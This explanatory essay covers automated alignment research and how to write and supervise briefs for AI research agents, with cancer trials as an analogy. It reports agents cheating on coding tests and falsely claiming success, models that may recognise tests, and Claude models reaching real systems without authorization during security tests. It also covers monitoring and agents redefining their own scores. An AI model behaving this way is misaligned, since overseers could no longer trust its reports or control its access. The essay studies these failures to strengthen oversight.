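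Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not expect from a person. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce papers faster than people can read them carefully, and later systems may use arguments that people cannot follow. If agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

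There is some evidence that agents misreport their work. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These rates do not show how often agents mislead people about ordinary research, because no agent could have completed these tasks honestly. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors agents make today are fairly easy to catch.

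### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the papers badly. Suppose that researchers start with even odds that a system is safe. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds, so

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})} = 1 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024,$$

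and the remaining risk is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten papers rest on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, and that they would all be right or wrong together. They then count as a single paper. The odds are 2 to 1, and the risk is 33%.

| How the ten papers are related | Odds that the system is safe | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
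| 5% chance that a shared assumption is false and makes all ten worthless | About 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Two groups of five, each counting as one paper | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| All ten count as one paper | 2 to 1 | 33% |

The second row is probably the most realistic. In that row, if the assumption is false, the papers are as likely to look reassuring for a dangerous system as for a safe one. A 5% chance that the assumption is false raises the risk almost fiftyfold. A hundred more papers that depend on the assumption would leave the risk at 4.8%, while one equally strong paper that did not depend on it would cut the risk to about 2.5%.

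Cancer trials often report several measures that come from the same scans. A trial might find that a drug shrank more tumors, made responses last longer and delayed progression. If the doctors reading the scans knew who had received the drug, their hopes could have made all three results look better. If the drug also damages the heart, none of the three will show it. Effects on response rate and progression-free survival agreed closely in the FDA's lung cancer analysis, but counting them as two independent reasons to expect longer survival would have led to overconfidence.

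Researchers can account for known connections between results, such as two papers that use the same method. Hidden connections are harder to account for, and Bowkis and colleagues do not think current methods for supervising AI solve this problem. In one such method, two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to judge only one disputed step. Debate works best when the claim depends on a chain of logical steps, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

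### The case for ordinary science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating much of this work. He argued in 2025 that a lot of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. Companies will also want agents that do those sciences well, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems. Carlsmith makes an exception for research closer to philosophy or forecasting, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. He also treats scheming agents as a separate, harder problem.

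The history of cancer staging gives his view some support. Stage migration led people to misinterpret accurate numbers, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the mistake. Feinstein and colleagues still exposed it with data on patients' symptoms. Many errors of interpretation in alignment research may be testable in the same way once someone suspects them.

But someone has to suspect them first. A reviewer can confirm a flaw that an agent points out much more easily than the agent's claim that there are no others. Bowkis and colleagues could also accept that most alignment experiments are ordinary science and still worry about the final step of judging what the experiments imply for a more capable system. Their disagreement with Carlsmith is partly about how much depends on that judgment.

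Another reply is that researchers can already measure many failures, as the experiments on ten kinds of bad behavior showed. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers can also learn from failures outside the laboratory, as long as the damage is limited.

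Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

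These incidents gave Anthropic real feedback, but Anthropic had to search for them. When a cancer patient dies, someone records the death whether or not anyone is studying the drug, but misbehavior by an AI system may leave no record except a transcript that nobody reads. And when Claude is used to search for Claude's misconduct, the reviewer might overlook the same things as the model it reviews.

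### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Companies already have to make the kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the current models' training, and tests of their behavior.

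These four different kinds of evidence are better than four versions of the same test, but they are not fully independent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, both the current results and the reassuring experience with earlier models could be weaker evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can catch mistakes but is not really an outside opinion.

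In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reason matters because more capable models will not have the same limits. Similarly, if a very low dose of a drug harms nobody, doctors still do not know whether a high dose is safe.

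The reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second point is serious because tests that would look reassuring whether the risk was high or low provide no evidence about it, no matter how many are run. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

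Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not examine all the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug if the evidence is too weak.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic shared extensive nonpublic data for it, giving METR much more access than before. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement should be easier to resolve than the one about hidden misalignment,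 because researchers can measure the speed of AI development.

### What evidence could settle

Several disagreements about automated alignment research are also about testable facts. The first two tests in the table are based on proposals by Bowkis and colleagues.

| Question | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents judge research that people find hard to judge? | Give agents the records of finished projects whose results they have not seen, and compare their conclusions with what happened | Finished projects may be easier to judge than a new and more capable system |
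| Can reviewers find subtle errors with help from agents? | Have one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them | Real errors may differ from planted ones |
| Do different agents make the same mistakes? | Give the same problems to agents from several developers and compare their errors | Shared training data may give them all the same blind spot |
| Do safety tests predict behavior after release? | Compare each model's test results with the incidents people later discover | Undiscovered incidents would make the tests look better than they are |

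If agents did well on all four, Carlsmith's optimism would look much more justified. If they kept missing the same errors, a large body of favorable research would deserve much less trust than its size suggests.

None of these tests can show directly that the results will still hold for a much more capable system. Cancer researchers had a similar problem when delayed progression became a weaker guide to survival in colorectal cancer, but they could detect the change by running more trials and counting deaths. Developers of a powerful AI system might have to deploy it to get the equivalent data. They will have to decide how much risk to accept before they have that data, and people who agree that the risk is 5% may still disagree about whether to deploy it.

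## Writing and supervising the brief for an AI research agent

A principal often has to act before anyone knows whether an early result will hold up. In a written brief, the principal can decide in advance how much weight to give such results and who will check them. Suppose a foundation wants an AI agent to "find treatments for pancreatic cancer". The table turns that request into a brief with seven steps. The entries are illustrative, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

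| Step | What the foundation might write | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and limits | Patients should live longer, with no more pain or fatigue than on standard treatment. The agent may not order materials or start experiments without approval. | Evidence: tests on agents doing computer tasks |
| 2. Definitions | "Pancreatic cancer" means adenocarcinoma that has spread, staged by the rules in force on the start date. "Treatment" includes drug combinations. | Evidence: the cancer record, and tests on agents that write research reports |
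| 3. Chain of measures | Every measure from deaths down to the agent's computed score | Evidence: the cancer record |
| 4. Transfer hypotheses | Why each measure should predict the one above it, and how well it has done so | Evidence from drug trials; untested as an instruction to agents |
| 5. Working level | The agent may use its score to choose compounds for laboratory tests, and for nothing else. | Proposal, supported by arithmetic |
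| 6. Checks | Hidden test compounds, monthly audits and rules for stopping | Evidence for hidden tests; the audit schedule is a proposal |
| 7. Authority | The agent may propose a new score. Others test it, and the foundation decides. | Proposal |

### Purpose, limits and definitions

Agents often finish a task without noticing that the instructions left out a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access rights to a folder. Each task had one version with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were vague or missing. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of their runs and almost always obeyed the restrictions. When the restrictions were missing, they finished 77.5%, but every finished run broke at least one restriction.

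The test's design partly explains this result, because the agents had tools that broke the unstated rules, and they could not have known all of those rules. But an agent with an incomplete brief is in the same position. The foundation would receive finished work with nothing in it to show that the brief had left out a limit.

Limits are easier to enforce if someone can check them. An instruction to "avoid side effects" leaves the agent to decide how much nerve damage an extra month of life is worth. The writer of the brief can make that decision in advance by setting a limit such as "no more pain or fatigue than on standard treatment", measured on a named questionnaire.

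The definitions need the same care. Most pancreatic cancers are adenocarcinomas, which usually kill quickly, but some are neuroendocrine tumors, which tend to grow more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that one-year survival is 40% for adenocarcinomas and 90% for neuroendocrine tumors. If the share of patients with neuroendocrine tumors rises from 5% to 20%, overall survival rises from 42.5% to 50% even though treatment hasn't improved. Setting the staging rules on the start date and keeping them unchanged likewise prevents stage migration, in which reclassifying patients raises survival in every stage.

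In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how missing definitions affect agents that search the literature and write reports. They first studied questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent. In 176 cases, the researcher later added information missing from the first version, most often the scope of the question (45%) or a precise technical term (37%). They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the resulting questions to three agents.

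The reports covered less of what the full question asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed the gaps. Removing preferences, such as those about the answer's format, usually did less harm, so a principal with little time should spend it on scope and terminology.

### The chain for pancreatic cancer

The next two steps are to list the measures and write down why each should predict the one above it. The evidence in this table comes from other cancers or from drug research in general, so the foundation would have to replace it with evidence on pancreatic cancer where there is any.

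| Measure | Typical wait | Transfer hypothesis | Evidence to put beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from pancreatic cancer | Many years | None, since this is the purpose | None needed |
| Survival in a randomized trial | Years | Patients outside the trial will benefit too | Trial patients may be younger or healthier |
| Tumor shrinkage in patients | Weeks to months | Drugs that shrink more tumors lengthen life more | Weak in advanced lung cancer ($R^2$ of 0.09) |
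| Tumor shrinkage in mice | Months | What works in mice works in people | Weak: by Javorsky's account, over 90% of such treatments fail |
| Death of tumor cells in a dish | Days | The drug reaches the tumor and spares healthy tissue | Weak: cerivastatin inhibited leukemia cells but had caused fatal muscle damage |
| Computed score | Seconds | High-scoring compounds kill tumor cells | Unknown until a laboratory tests compounds the agent has not seen |

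By writing the chain down, the foundation can see where it can leave out a weak link. Metastatic pancreatic cancer usually kills quickly, so a trial can measure survival directly, as the FDA's draft guidance advises. The foundation can then use tumor shrinkage only to decide which drugs to test in a trial.

In his 2026 essay *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Ben Moskowitz proposes that the agent optimize at the cheapest and fastest level where the evidence of transfer is strong enough for the stakes. The stakes matter because the same score can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another.

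### What a computed screen can support

Suppose the agent starts with 10,000 compounds, of which 100 would work. Its screen catches 90% of these and wrongly passes 5% of the other 9,900. It then reports 90 compounds that work and 495 that do not, so the share of its 585 hits that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

A screen that correctly rejects 95% of useless compounds still produces mostly false hits, because useless compounds are so common. The screen is still valuable because it makes each laboratory test about 15 times as productive as testing compounds at random, when only about six in 585 would work. The hits are therefore worth testing on cells, but a hit alone is a very poor reason to give a compound to a patient.

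The value of a second test depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and the laboratory applies it to all 585 hits. In each row below, it catches 90% of the working compounds among those hits.

| Compounds that pass | Working | Useless | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both tests, with independent errors | 81 | About 25 | 77% |
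| Both tests, if a fifth of the false hits always fool both | 81 | About 119 | 41% |
| Both tests, if every false hit fools both | 81 | 495 | 14% |

In the last row, the second test does slight harm because it removes nine working compounds and no useless ones. Two tests can make the same errors for simple reasons. If both measure light from a dye, a compound that glows by itself may give a false result in both. As with the ten safety papers that shared an assumption, another test of the same kind would add little.

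Proposing more candidates does not solve the problem either. If the agent proposes 100,000 compounds and still only 100 of them work, the same screen yields 5,085 hits, of which less than 2% are real. A foundation that rewarded the agent for the number of hits would count this as an almost ninefold improvement, even though the agent had proposed no more compounds that work.

These error rates are optimistic, since no laboratory test predicts benefit to patients nearly this well. The foundation can estimate the cell tests' actual error rates by adding compounds whose effects on cells it already knows, including some useless ones, to the batch being tested. It should also record which useless compounds pass both tests, since it can't work out how many do from the separate error rates.

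### Audits and stopping rules

The foundation should withhold at least one test from the agent. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, held-out tests helped to show which gains were real. But a held-out test loses its value if the agent sees the result each month and adjusts its methods, because the agent will soon be optimizing for that test too. The foundation can reserve several sets of compounds and use each set only once.

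Moskowitz suggests auditing the agent on a schedule, even when everything looks fine, and also in response to signs such as experiments that no longer match the agent's predictions, a score that stops improving or candidates that all start to look alike.

To set a stopping rule, the foundation has to know what an audit can detect. Suppose a laboratory retests 20 randomly chosen hits each month with a slower, more reliable method. If 15% of hits are real, the chance that all 20 fail is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%, so a month with no successes is a good reason to pause. But if the share of real hits falls by half, to 7.5%, that chance rises only to about 21%. An audit this small will usually detect a collapse but miss a gradual decline, so the laboratory should also add up the results over several months.

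The audit should include compounds from the middle of the ranking. If the top compounds do no better than those in the middle, a higher score no longer indicates a better compound, as may have happened near the top of the rankings in the alignment experiments.

After a bad audit, someone has to work out the cause, and Moskowitz distinguishes three. If the agent has not searched enough, it should continue. If the score is at fault, it has to change, because more searching will only produce more false hits. If there is no adequate test for what the project needs, the next task is to build one. For pancreatic cancer, this might be a better laboratory test of whether a drug can penetrate a tumor.

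The brief also needs a rule for when the search has succeeded, because the agent can always find another compound to improve. The foundation might stop the search once three unrelated compounds have passed every laboratory test, then spend the rest of its money on testing them further. It should set that number before seeing any results.

### A fixed or a revisable objective

A principal can give the agent a fixed score or let it revise the score as it learns. Moskowitz argues for letting it revise. He asked Claude Opus to "cure aging", and it proposed an automated farm of killifish, small fish whose short lives would let researchers test treatments quickly. He thinks this is a good idea, but a system whose fixed score was fish lifespan would keep extending the fish's lives even after researchers had stopped learning anything about human aging from them.

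*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that revises its own objectives. A scientist describes the goal in words and can suggest initial objectives. One agent plans what to measure, another writes a program that turns each objective into a score, and a search program looks for candidates that score well. Another agent examines the results for flaws, and the planner uses those findings to change the objectives for the next round. Scientists can review both the plans and the analysis, only the analysis, or neither.

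When SAGA designed antibiotics, the analyzing agent found that the molecules with the highest predicted activity looked less and less like usable drugs. Many contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added scores for stability in the body and resemblance to known drugs, and the next molecules improved on both. A version of SAGA with fixed objectives kept raising predicted activity while the other properties got worse. In another task, designing equipment to separate two liquids, a program rewarded only for purity added machinery that did nothing. SAGA added an objective for cost.

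Du and colleagues also tested some designs in the laboratory.

| Task | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli* | 28 | Four blocked more than 80% of growth, together with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. One of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. |
| Small antibodies that attach to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumors escape the immune system | 24 | Three attached |

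These are respectable first results, but they do not show that revising the objectives helped. Du and colleagues report no laboratory tests of designs from the fixed-objective version, so the comparison with that version rests on computed measures. The agents did not see these measures during the search, which is a safeguard. However, one of the measures was resemblance to known drugs, which is very close to an objective that SAGA added for itself.

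The combined score that SAGA developed for antibodies separated the three that attached from the 21 that did not ($p$ = 0.03), which no single measure did. Because only three attached, this result needs to be repeated on new designs.

SAGA could not yet take on the pancreatic cancer brief by itself. It needs objectives that a computer can score, and nobody can compute whether patients will live longer. It also has to be told what kind of thing to design. Du and colleagues say that for a goal like finding a drug for a disease, a future version would have to decide whether to look for a small molecule, an antibody or something else.

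### The risk of letting an agent change its own measure

An agent that can revise its measure can make success easier to show. It does not have to intend this. Suppose none of its compounds work, and it tries 20 measures, each with a 5% chance of making them look effective by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The agent could then give a sensible biological reason for preferring that measure. If someone else tests new compounds on the chosen measure alone, the chance of a lucky success falls back to 5%. The NHS-Galleri researchers similarly committed to one main measure in advance.

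Moskowitz calls this objection legitimate and perhaps the biggest engineering hurdle for his proposal. He would let only an authorized outside process change the ultimate purpose and the safety limits. Changes to lower-level measures would stay open to inspection, and different parties would propose, test and approve them.

In the pancreatic cancer project, the agent might notice that its best compounds kill healthy cells as well as tumor cells, and propose subtracting the damage to healthy cells from the score. An outside laboratory then tests compounds the agent has never seen, without knowing which ones each score favors, and reports which score better predicts the results of a slower test. The foundation decides whether to adopt the new score. If it does, the agent recalculates all earlier results so that nobody mistakes the change in scoring for progress.

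The separation is weaker if three copies of the same model fill the three roles, since they may share a blind spot. Separating the roles also takes time. Moskowitz warns that human review may become a bottleneck if AI greatly speeds up the rest of the research, though he does not think this is inevitable. The foundation could let the agent explore with an unapproved score but not count any success by that score until the outside test is complete.

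Moskowitz describes his design as a research agenda and says that none of its safeguards guarantees alignment. Still, a brief can fix some parts and leave others open to revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how much harm an incomplete score can do if nobody ever updates it, which is a strong argument against fixing the lower measures permanently. There is no comparable argument for letting the agent change the purpose, the limits or the final test, because those exist to catch its mistakes.

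### Asking when the goal is unclear

No brief will anticipate everything, so the agent should ask when something important is missing. Current agents do this badly. In the AM-Bench tests, agents whose briefs were missing restrictions asked so rarely that, by the researchers' estimate, full answers to all their questions would have raised the success rate from zero to only 3.2%. The agents that Wen, Dong and colleagues tested usually showed no sign of noticing what was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Those reports often lost more quality than reports from agents that had noticed nothing, possibly because the gaps they noticed were larger.

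Part of the cause may be how developers train models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that the usual training rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages a model from replying with a question.

Telling agents to ask about ambiguities helps somewhat. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 211 search questions, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguities in each. A simulated user supplied a clue whenever the agent asked about an ambiguity. The best model answered 43.1% of the questions correctly without a reminder that they might be ambiguous. The reminder raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Agents that kept searching when they should have asked often did worse than those that guessed.

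Timing matters at least as much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks.

| When the agent received the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
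| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost about three quarters of its benefit if the agent received it 30% of the way through its work. Late information about the data seems to have done more harm than good, perhaps because the agent had to undo work, but the samples were small. In a separate test where agents could ask questions freely, one model asked in 52% of sessions, another in 23% and a third never. The two that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is far too late for questions about the goal. These models were from 2025.

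The foundation can deal with this by requiring a round of questions before work starts. *IntentRL* (2026) trained an agent to ask such questions before a research report was written, and found that the reports improved even when the original request was fairly complete. In those cases, though, report quality depended mainly on the search and reasoning that followed.

An agent that asks about every missing detail wastes the principal's time, and some gaps do no harm. *LHAW* (2026), the source of Gulati and colleagues' tasks, includes many tasks in which agents succeed despite the missing detail. A question is worth asking if its answer could change what the agent does by enough to justify the interruption.

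Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an agent. It imagines several things the user might mean, simulates the answer to a question under each, and asks only if the expected gain is larger than the cost. Suppose the pancreatic cancer agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the foundation means advanced disease and a 40% chance that it means early disease. Its work is worth 100 points if it guesses correctly and 20 if it does not. Acting on the likelier meaning is worth

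$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 20 = 68$$

points, while asking first is worth 100 minus the cost of the question. The agent should ask unless the question costs more than 32 points.

In a test of household planning with simulated users, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44%. The method also adapted when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterward, since asking first then often had no advantage. In a drug project, users can make such corrections while the agent is reading papers, but not after it has spent a year's laboratory budget. The method also depends on the agent thinking of the right possibilities, so it doesn't protect against violating a limit the agent never considers.

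### Treating the score as evidence

An agent can also allow for gaps in the brief by treating the score as evidence of what the principal wants rather than a complete definition of it. This is one way to include the uncertainty that Russell asks for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer tells it to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer didn't think of lava, so the score has no sensible penalty for it, and a robot that takes the score literally may drive through it.

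Their robot instead asks which true goals could have led a reasonable designer to write this score for the places the designer had in mind. In symbols,

$$P(\text{true goal} \mid \text{score}) \propto P(\text{score} \mid \text{true goal, expected setting}) \times P(\text{true goal}).$$

The designer did not expect lava, so they would have written the same score whether they hated lava or did not care about it. The robot therefore cannot infer from the score how the designer feels about lava. To be safe, the robot plans for the worst plausible case and goes around the lava.

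The foundation's agent could reason the same way about the liver. Suppose the foundation wrote its score for a group of compounds that do not affect the liver, and the agent then finds a new type of compound that scores 12, compared with 10 for the old one, but damages liver cells. An agent that followed the score literally would pick the new compound, while one that knew where the score came from would see that it doesn't account for liver damage, and would stay with the old compound or ask.

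In simulated worlds made of grid squares, the method avoided lava much more reliably than literal optimization, even when the robot had no sensor for lava. It worked less well when the robot first had to sort each square into one of the familiar types of ground, because it could mistake lava for one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. That is a serious drawback in drug research, where the aim is to find something new. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer a question when it is uncertain, which would let it investigate the surprise without acting on it.

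Nobody has shown that this works for a goal as complex as treating cancer. The foundation can still use the idea by stating in the brief which compounds and experiments it had in mind when it chose the score. A person or an agent can then see when the project has moved beyond those compounds and experiments.

### Deciding how much to delegate

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when an imperfectly aligned agent is still worth using. They consider how closely its aims match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which options and problems it has access to (its "reach").

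They prove that a principal should let an agent make every kind of decision only under very demanding conditions. If the two share aims, the principal must trust the agent's estimates completely, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must expect the same. If their aims may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences once she knows them. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less.

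An example from the longer 2025 version of the paper shows the trade-off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gains 2 points on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, this information would let him earn her about 2.33 points on average. But he values opening the box either 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, with equal probability. His choices therefore earn her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

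The answer can reverse when the delegate has access to more options. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from the same three plus two better ones. They think alike, but if each picks a box at random, Alice earns 0.67 points on average from her own choice and 1.9 from Bob's. An AI agent that can search millions of compounds may likewise be worth using despite some misalignment. It may also have access to harmful options that the foundation would never have had.

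The paper combines these factors in a score that counts missed gains as losses, which can lead to the wrong decision. In one example, Alice pays Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box that holds either a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. According to the score, she should hire him, but his choices would earn her at most about $23 on average, less than his fee. She would do better to leave the box closed and not hire him, so comparing expected payoffs directly is safer.

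The theory also assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and aims, which Herrmann and colleagues say is rarely true of AI systems. The theory does not provide the probabilities, which people may get wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes how people who misjudge how closely an AI's choices match their own may delegate when they should not.

Even so, it is useful to distinguish between delegating one kind of decision and delegating all of them. The foundation could reasonably let the agent rank compounds for cell tests, where mistakes do little harm and a laboratory soon finds them, but that would not justify letting it choose the dose for the first patient.

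### Warning signs

The checks in this table are proposals based on failures in cancer trials and in tests of AI agents. Nobody has measured how many problems they would catch.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The score keeps rising, but results on a slower test do not | Test compounds from the top and middle of the ranking without revealing which are which; stop using the score if they do equally well |
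| Two tests agree even on compounds that researchers know to be useless | Add a test that works in a different way |
| The agent proposes a new measure after a bad result | Have someone else compare the old and new measures on compounds the agent has not seen |
| Compounds or patients disappear from the analysis | Account for every one that entered |
| The agent submits the same compound repeatedly and its score varies | Limit the number of attempts and report the average |
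| Survival improves in each stage of the disease but not overall | Reclassify all patients by the original staging rules |
| The best compounds are unlike those for which the foundation chose the score | Treat the score as unreliable for them until a laboratory has tested several |
| The agent starts a long task without asking anything | Have it restate the goal, the limits and its assumptions before it continues |
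| The agent reports success, but the code or laboratory records describe a different experiment | Compare the records with the written plan, and rerun the planned experiment |
| People start relying on a provisional result, as with accelerated approval, and no one has scheduled the final test | Start the final test first, and set a date on which the permission to use the result expires |
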